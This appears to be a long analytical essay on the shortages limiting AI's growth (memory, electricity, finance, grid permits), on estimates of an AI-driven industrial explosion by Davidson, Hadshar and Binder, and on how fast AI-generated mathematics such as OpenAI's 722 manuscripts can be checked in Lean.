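People often describe the shortages as a sequence in which solving one exposed the next, and Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, presents finance as the latest. An online calculator from Stanford illustrates the same idea with a model in which usable compute grows only as fast as the slowest of four inputs. With chip production growing 45% a year, networking 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, compute grows 15%. If energy grew 50% instead, memory bandwidth would become the limit. The calculator's designers call it a toy, and it is far too pessimistic about recent years, when AI computing capacity more than tripled annually. Capacity could grow faster than the supply of memory and power because newer chips do more with each watt and AI companies took over memory and power that others would have used.

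The shortages also overlapped rather than occurring one after another. Processors ran short first. In early 2023, as demand for Nvidia's AI chips took off, memory makers had 31 weeks of unsold stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. That glut was over by 2024 and a memory shortage followed, but processors did not become plentiful in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose about 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026, because customers who could not get newer chips settled for older ones. AI agents were also making ordinary central processors scarce. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one central processor for every AI chip, while chatbots need one for every twelve.

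Memory prices have risen the most steeply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) reports that the contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, earned 369% more revenue than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%.

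Buyers are paying higher prices for memory because they cannot do without it. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. Together, these figures imply that the companies will spend about 9% less on everything else that year. Similarly, during the oil shocks, spending on fuel as a share of output rose almost in proportion to the price of fuel.

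Money became scarce in autumn 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, yields on some bonds and loans for AI infrastructure have passed 10%, and some banks and insurers are close to the limit of what they will risk on data centres. SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng* reports that some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded about 15% in October. Its competitor Nebius could not carry out a planned high-yield bond issue and took a secured loan of $3.5 billion instead. Lenders are worried partly because of the other shortages. Some customers may cancel if a data centre is three or six months late, so a shortage of equipment such as transformers can make it harder to borrow as well as delay construction.

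The shortages therefore overlapped, and they affect one another. In TrendForce's main scenario, reported in 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), the price of ordinary DRAM stops rising in late 2027 and falls in 2028, partly because memory makers are expanding and partly because politics, limited power and tighter finance may slow the building of data centres. If memory does get cheaper in 2028, it could be because a shortage of something else, such as power, is limiting demand for it.

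### How short is electricity?

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while world demand grew by 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Energy Central puts the increase at 50% for data centres built for AI. The IEA's latest forecast, reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), is that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. This is growth of about 15% a year, three quarters of it due to AI.

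The IEA's forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has barely changed, even though spending has soared. It rose only from 945 terawatt-hours to 950 between 2025 and spring 2026, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a reviewer of the agency's first report on AI. Over the same period, the IEA found that five technology companies had spent over $400 billion in a year, mostly on data centres, and it expected their spending to rise another 75% in 2026. The slides of the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attribute the steady forecast to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. If so, part of the extra money is going towards higher prices instead of more data centres, as the memory figures also suggest.

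Even so, 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracked with satellite images grew from under 2 gigawatts of capacity to about 17 in two years, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

Developers lack grid connections where they want to build, but the world is not running out of electricity for AI. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* cites an estimate that AI used about 1.6% of American grid power in 2024 and could use 7% by 2028. The IEA finds, however, that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak.

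Texas is the extreme case. By August 2026 its queue for grid connections held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, with a total demand of over 474 gigawatts, compared with the state's record of a little over 90. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT, the grid operator, delayed its first group study of large new users and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott halted state permits. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that Texas began issuing permits again on 16 November, but that there was no public sign of an end to the grid pause by 28 November. ERCOT has until 10 December to report its findings.

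Much of the queue for grid power in Texas is probably not real demand. When ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, sorted the projects in September, it provisionally put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and 128 in a second tier, and excluded 302 from the study. Reserving power early helps developers avoid a shortage later, but when everyone reserves more than they will use, real projects face a longer queue. Memory chip buyers do something similar. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers.

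Some obstacles are political. By one count in the Hindustan Times article, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Opponents worry especially about electricity bills. The IEA has found no consistent link between data centres and higher prices, but households may pay more when a utility builds new lines and spreads the cost over all its customers.

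Developers can get some of this consent by paying for it. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that Abbott wants data centres to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need and to report how much water they use. A more capable AI might help a company meet such conditions cheaply, but it could not have ended the permitting pause without the governor.

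### Why new supply takes years

*The IEA Weighs in* reports the agency's estimates that buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and about five for gas turbines. New transmission lines can take even longer, three to five times the one to five years needed to complete a wind or solar farm.

A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Even an existing plant cannot quickly make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type AI chips need. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* explains that manufacturers make HBM by stacking layers of memory, a complex process that is hard to expand.

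Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* notes that only a limited number of foundries can make the superalloys and coatings that advanced turbines require. Making more turbines may therefore require more foundries first.

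Connecting a data centre to the grid also takes time, because the grid operator has to work out whether existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. That depends on which other projects go ahead. ERCOT's group study was meant to deal with this by considering many projects together.

Suppliers also choose to expand slowly. Since 2024 the five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion, but the 50 or so largest hardware suppliers have raised theirs by only half. TSMC's investment has fallen from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third, even though its most advanced factories are at full capacity. Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and ran it less than 80% full. Turbine makers are similarly wary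 after a decade of flat demand. IDC (2026) finds that the big memory makers are choosing profit over volume.

Shulman predicted that an AI boom would largely overcome this reluctance, but so far it has only partly done so. The memory glut of 2023 gives suppliers good reason for caution, and they cannot know how much of the present demand comes from hoarding or from projects that nobody will build. Better forecasts from AI could help, but suppliers would still bear the loss if a new factory sat idle. Long-term contracts help more because they divide that risk between supplier and buyer.

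### Who has relieved the shortages so far?

Most of the visible relief has come from people investing, substituting and doing without. Memory makers moved production from ordinary DRAM to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips. This left more memory for AI companies and less for everyone else, and shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. There is little production left to shift, because data centres already take roughly 70% of the world's memory output. Taking all of it would give them only about 1.4 times as much as they have now.

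Redesigning chips to use less memory can make the supply last further. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that Nvidia may reduce the memory stacks on a future chip from 12 layers to 8. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips. But each unit of memory would cost 10–20% more, and the chips would handle some large models less well.

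Many developers are trying to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. Energy Central reports the IEA's estimate that on-site gas plants with 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity could power American data centres by 2030. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, developers had proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site power but were building only 5.6. Owners have to build 30–70% more capacity than they need, and they have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection.

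Flexible demand looks cheaper. A data centre that agrees to cut its use when electricity is short can sometimes connect sooner, because the grid operator does not have to guarantee it power during the few hours of highest demand. Batteries or on-site generators can keep its computers running in those hours.

AI companies have also rationed their computing power. In spring 2026, Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at busy times, and OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other products. Heim expects that companies will eventually raise prices instead.

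### What has AI itself contributed?

AI has slightly eased the shortages of chips and electricity, though most of the precise figures come from companies that sell AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests algorithms, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. At Google's scale these savings are large, but the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it expands by 0.7% about every two days.

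Google's claims about chip design are more disputed. Its researchers reported in 2021 that an AI could arrange the blocks of a chip at least as well as human engineers, and in under six hours. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, found that an older optimisation method often did better. Google replied that the team had not trained the AI properly beforehand. Even if the AI had been clearly better, it would have done little to relieve the present shortage, because finished designs still have to wait for TSMC's production lines.

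The largest figures for AI's help to the grid are estimates of its potential. The IEA suggested in 2025 that sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines. Operators normally set a line's limit for hot, still weather, but a system that tracks actual conditions can let the line carry more when it is cool or windy. However, Eco-Business reports that deployment of AI tools for energy and climate is lagging behind AI's own demand for power.

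Better algorithms have probably saved much more compute than these tools. The compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, though human researchers made most of that progress before AI could do much research. AI does now save compute in ChatGPT's automatic mode, which decides whether a question needs a large model or a small one. But Heim notes that users of a cheaper model also get less intelligence, so part of the saving may come from giving them a worse product, as may have happened with automated code review.

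### Why efficiency has not ended the shortage

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap steam power spread to industries that had never used it. The growth in use of a resource that follows when people use it more efficiently is called the rebound effect. If a new method halves the electricity an AI task takes, running 1.5 times as many tasks uses 25% less electricity in total, running twice as many uses the same amount, and running four times as many uses twice as much.

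AI is getting cheaper and more efficient, but its total electricity use keeps rising because more people use it and they ask more of it. According to Chicago Booth, the price of a million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) at roughly GPT-3's quality fell from $60 in late 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024, a tenfold fall each year. The best models of 2024 cost far more. The IEA finds that the electricity needed per AI task is falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". But an agent or a reasoning model can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per request as a simple chatbot. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly token use quadrupled between January and March 2026.

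In March 2026, Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs. Memory makers' shares fell briefly, but forecasters still expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to exceed supply for at least three years.

A resource can therefore stay scarce while output grows quickly. If a data centre has a fixed supply of 100 megawatts and its efficiency doubles every year, it does 32 times as much work after five years. If customers would buy 100 times as much, electricity still limits the data centre as much as it did at the start, and its grid connection may be worth more than ever. Someone judging by the price of connections would think the bottleneck was as bad as before, although output had doubled every year.

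Such lasting scarcity does not refute the chain argument's claim about growth, because output keeps growing. But it does not support the claim either, since output that doubles every year is growing rapidly but not accelerating. Growth would accelerate only if efficiency doubled in ever shorter times or the supply of power started growing too.

### What can a shortage of a few years prove?

New supply takes two to five years and demand took off in 2023, so both sides should have expected a shortage in 2026. A turbine ordered in 2024 with a five-year wait will not arrive until 2029. But anyone who expected today's AI to remove physical bottlenecks within months was wrong.

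The memory shortage may well end without much help from AI. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, but EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that increases will slow to between zero and 5% a quarter by late 2027. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, already warns that there could later be too much capacity. But industry sources cited by Han (2026) in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* expect leading makers to supply 30–50% less over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total output to keep growing, so those sources may be describing the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

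If new factories end the shortage, that will support premise 4 of the chain argument, that high prices attract solutions. It will be little evidence of what AI can do, because memory makers have ended shortages this way for decades. A fall in the time it takes to build a factory would be better evidence. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years and "there are no shortcuts". If factories begun in 2030 still take that long, despite much more capable AI, AI will have done little about one of the delays that matter most to its growth. But if they take only a year, there will be a much stronger case that later bottlenecks are resolved faster than earlier ones.

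## Could automated factories remove the limits on physical production?

The chain argument holds only if factories can be built much faster than the two to three years TSMC quotes, and can multiply without waiting for human workers. Robots and factories that make more robots and factories would be the physical counterpart of AI that does AI research. They would add to the physical capacity that caps the value of intelligence in the "intelligence saturation" model.

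In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect explosive industrial growth once AI can replace human researchers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate the speed of that growth in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones or similar devices, as Shulman imagined, and coordinates large projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI masters cognitive work.

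In the second stage, robots replace human physical labour. The factories together must be able to make every part of the robots and of the factories, but no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger objects. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster because small things are quicker to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than animals. It is also the most speculative stage, since nobody has built such machines.

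They expect the first stage alone to raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to 10.

The factor of two for workers has reasonable support. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the best workers (three standard deviations above average) produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. The factor of three comes from studies in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The doubling of the manual workforce is a guess, and it is probably too high for the whole world, where manual workers already outnumber office workers.

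Multiplying the three factors also counts some gains twice, since good workers are part of what makes good firms productive. And twelve times as much effective labour would produce less than twelve times as much output if the machines, materials and electricity stayed the same. A tenfold gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### How quickly could robots double?

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number with today's physical technology. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all of that value were new buildings and machines, manufacturers could duplicate their own in about two years (5.4/2.6). Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI management would cut this by a factor of two to four, which gives a year or less. The calculation leaves out the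 mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers also depend on.

Their other method, which they trust less, is to estimate how long a humanoid (human-shaped) robot would take to earn back its cost. The simplest version gives five months. Allowing for obstacles such as the need to build new factories raises this to between one and two years, and savings on human planning lower it to about one year. Their conclusion is also imprecise, since they give the doubling time as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

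Learning could shorten the doubling time, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their cost halves. Halving the cost would halve the doubling time. If the cost halves after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within six years.

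This can't continue indefinitely, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast it could get. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex things can copy themselves quickly, but animals don't have to make steel or computer chips to reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar also extend the learning curve until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Depending on how fast costs fall, the doubling time drops to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd, so at least the steeper curves must fail long before that point.

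| Input to the estimates | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value that manufacturers add per dollar of buildings and machines | 48 cents a year | Measured |
| Best workers compared with the average | 1.6–1.9 times | Measured in some mostly manual jobs |
| Top firms compared with the average | 1.7–3.7 times | Measured, but partly due to better equipment |
| Growth in the manual workforce | 2 times | Guessed |
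| Speed-up of factories from AI management | 2–4 times | Guessed |
| Doublings before the cost of robots halves | 1–5 | Inferred mainly from other products |

Measured output per dollar of machinery suggests that growth could be fast. The case for growth that keeps accelerating depends on the learning curve for robots, and nobody has good data on that.

### An economy that copies itself

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on the forum LessWrong, makes a much more detailed estimate. Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, together with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He then calculates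 the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together if they reinvest everything. In simplified notation, that rate, *g*, satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* gives the materials used up per unit of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the stock of equipment needed.

Suppose an economy produces only one good. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, and needs a stock of equipment worth 80 cents. If the remaining 50 cents is continuously reinvested in new equipment, the stock grows at a rate of 50/80, or about 63% a year, and output doubles in 1.1 years.

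The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Each row includes those above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time with today's working hours (years) | Doubling time with plants running day and night (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Industries pay for robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
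| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A doubling time of 3.0 years means growth of about 26% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth, while 2.2 years means about 37%. So even with no new technology beyond automation, growth could be around ten times the modern rate. Binder finds similar results for other rich countries. His agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he was one of two people who suggested their first method to them.

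These doubling times apply only after the economy's mix of industries has changed, with machinery rising from about 1% of American output to 17%. In Binder's simulation of this change, utilities (mainly electricity) are the slowest of the key industries to expand. If people save half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. If people save 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Measured by utilities, growth would therefore start at 11% to 18% a year, close to the fastest rate at which China has expanded its stock of factories and machines.

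After the change, growth in this model is fast but constant. To accelerate further, the economy would need better production methods. Binder estimates that existing methods, chosen to suit cheap robot labour, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of these would be older methods that need more labour but less equipment. A steel mill from 1947, for instance, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Other gains are more doubtful. For example, his upper estimates of how far engineers could replace durable equipment with cheaper, short-lived versions come from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them.

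### Energy, metals and building time

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines with present methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. An economy with factories running day and night could switch to nuclear power, but at the costs projected for 2030, its doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time would be 1.5 years, and the batteries would not last through the night.

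Metals matter less, though copper is the most limiting of the common ones because miners have already used much of the richest ore. Binder estimates that mining would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper if the economy doubled in size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. By then the ore would be close to the point where copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock and could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract.

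Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts electricity 61% as well, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area, but it weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper that miners produce each year, smelting it would use roughly 170 terawatt-hours a year, about a sixth of what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Substitution would therefore ease some of the scarcity of copper but increase demand for electricity by a manageable amount.

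Some substitutes are much worse. The best permanent magnets, which make electric motors compact, need the rare earth dysprosium to withstand heat. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Miners could produce more dysprosium, but only by extracting 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths.

The seabed holds more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land. Binder says the main obstacle to mining them is regulation, because the International Seabed Authority has not finished its rules. More capable AI might design better mining vehicles, but it could not approve the rules.

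Building time becomes a tighter limit as everything else improves. In a simplified economy, Binder shows that the growth rate *g* satisfies

g = r e^(−gL),

where *r* is the growth rate with no delay and *L* is the delay in years before new equipment comes into use. If *r* is 0.8 and *L* is one year, *g* is 0.49 and output doubles in 17 months. If machines become ten times as productive, *r* rises to 8 but *g* rises only to 1.6, so output still takes five months to double. Without the delay it would take one month.

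AI could probably shorten the delay. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. But concrete needs time to harden, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production. In his fastest scenario, Binder also assumes that regulation causes no delay, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to lag behind when technology speeds up. He leaves out queues too, counting a transformer as three months' work even though buyers now wait two to three years for one. Ignoring queues is reasonable once transformer factories are growing as fast as everything else, but too optimistic for the years before.

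### When one part does not multiply

Suppose a factory can build a copy of itself in one year, and every copy can do the same. One factory becomes 32 in five years. But if their product needs an imported component whose supply grows by 20% a year, output grows to only about 2.5 times its starting level, and more than 90% of the factories' capacity is idle by then.

In practice, the owners would stop adding factories and try to make the component themselves or design a product without it. Growth would then depend on how long that took. Input-output tables can hide such a problem because they average everything within an industry. They treat semiconductors as a single industry, so they assign the same mix of inputs to an ordinary chip and the most advanced one, although the advanced one depends on printing machines from ASML. Building more ordinary factories would do little to produce more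 of those machines.

Work that robots cannot do would have a similar effect. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to that task. If production doubled every year, this would take about 4.3 years, which he thinks is long enough to automate the task. But if the task needed specialists who train for many years, few people could move to it and production would reach the limit much sooner. His argument about babysitting and singing is stronger, because people can keep doing this work, like athletics, without slowing the factories.

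Binder also has to explain why owners would reinvest so much. His simulation assumes a planner who always builds whatever speeds up growth, whereas TSMC and the memory makers have held back for fear of idle factories. He expects competition between companies and countries to overcome this caution, and calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. The calculation implies that growth could stay fast even if people wanted to consume more, but it doesn't show that cautious suppliers would build more factories.

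He accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts that regulation could stop it, because the factories would move to a state or country that allowed them. This is a good reason to doubt a permanent worldwide halt, but a weaker reason to doubt delays of a few years, which would matter a great deal in an economy that might otherwise double in a year.

### How far along are general-purpose robots?

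Binder assumes in all his growth rates that robots can do the work of factories, mines and building sites. He accepts that current robots may lack the dexterity and intelligence for this, but expects advanced AI to solve both problems. In his favour, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and later to perform surgery, so machines can do delicate work under skilled control. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but we can't tell from such demonstrations how often a robot fails, or needs a person's help, during months of ordinary shifts.

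The number of robots is also growing far more slowly than the models require. Factories use about four million, and according to Davidson and Hadshar, the latest doubling in the world's robots took six years. Most of these robots are not general-purpose. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. Most were companions or conversational robots, such as SoftBank's Pepper, and they estimate that only about 100 were recent designs like Tesla's. Production has probably risen since, but from a very low base.

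Forecasts and targets are much higher. Binder cites a 2025 analysis in which Epoch AI considers it plausible that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, if demand surges. Epoch AI assumes that production of established kinds of robot can double every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, even if manufacturers had been making 100,000 humanoids a year in 2025, which is surely too high, they would not reach five million a year until some time between 2030 and 2032.

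Quoted prices for humanoid robots also mix current prices with targets and assumptions. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, but the $20,000 often quoted for Tesla's full-sized Optimus is a reported target. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 in his model for a robot that can replace a worker, though he puts current humanoid prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

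At $30,000, a robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker every hour of the year would pay for itself in six weeks. A less reliable robot that worked 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would take a year. A longer payback period alone would not prevent rapid growth. When Binder assumes that robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. That effect is larger than his later essay suggests. But if each robot needed a person standing by, the number of people would again limit the number of useful robots, no matter how cheap robots became.

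## Can AI check scientific results as fast as it produces them?

An economy of self-copying factories grows at a constant rate unless someone finds better production methods, and a new method is useful only after it has been validated. Validation means showing by proof, experiment or replication that a result is true or a product works. If AI proposes methods, molecules and theorems faster than anyone can validate them, validation becomes the next bottleneck.

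Checking a result can be easier or harder than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A chemist can name a candidate anti-ageing drug in seconds, but it takes decades to find out whether it lengthens lives.

The table orders fields roughly by the cost of a convincing check. The times are only orders of magnitude.

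| Type of check | Time for one check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Hours to days, mostly spent translating the proof | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
| Simulation | Hours to weeks | Whether the model matches reality |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to months | Whether the result holds under other conditions |
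| Long observation | Years to decades | Whether something else caused the outcome |

Software tests often run faster than anyone can translate a proof, but a proof gives more certainty for the money because it covers every case, including those nobody thought to test.

### 722 manuscripts at once

Mathematics is the field most favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof without laboratory equipment. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the user writes the theorem as a formal statement and breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program to test. The program checks each step against fixed rules of logic, and the proof fails if any step is invalid.

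On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that compute at $100 to $1,000. They report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

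Fewer than half of the results came with a machine-checked proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42%, citing OpenAI's repository, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third. Even at the higher figure, some 216 results had no complete Lean proof. If each took two weeks to check, one expert would need more than eight years to check them all.

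OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but one day is not enough to find every error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

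Even deciding what to read takes time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

### AI is making proofs cheaper to check

The shortage of checking may not last, because AI has become much better at translating proofs into Lean. In May 2026, Meta researchers claimed in a paper to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation worked. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours by 9 November.

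Checking can now take less time than discovery. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, finding the proof took about 88 hours, and translating and verifying it took another 17. Instant checking would have made the whole process only 1.2 times faster. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* relays OpenAI's claim that it had Lean versions of two October proofs the day after its models produced them.

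AI also helps check mathematics that people wrote. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but the argument had problems and grew to more than 500 pages. The proof passed a formal check in November 2026. The start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages.

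This is the best evidence so far for the chain argument. AI produced proofs faster than people could check them, and within months it was doing much of the checking too. But most other fields have nothing like Lean, and even in mathematics, people still have to do some of the checking.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Lean verifies that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. If the assumptions accidentally contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

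According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking that they match can take far less work than checking a whole proof. For example, the release includes a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mistake.

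Experts need more time to check results in harder subjects. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on consistent mathematics. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem, and said 15 days later that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

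A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof it was translated from is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the original proof was sound.

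Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. To control how fast one function varies, the written version uses four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean version uses five, so it proves a weaker result. They also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This limit concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show how often a good translator fails in practice.

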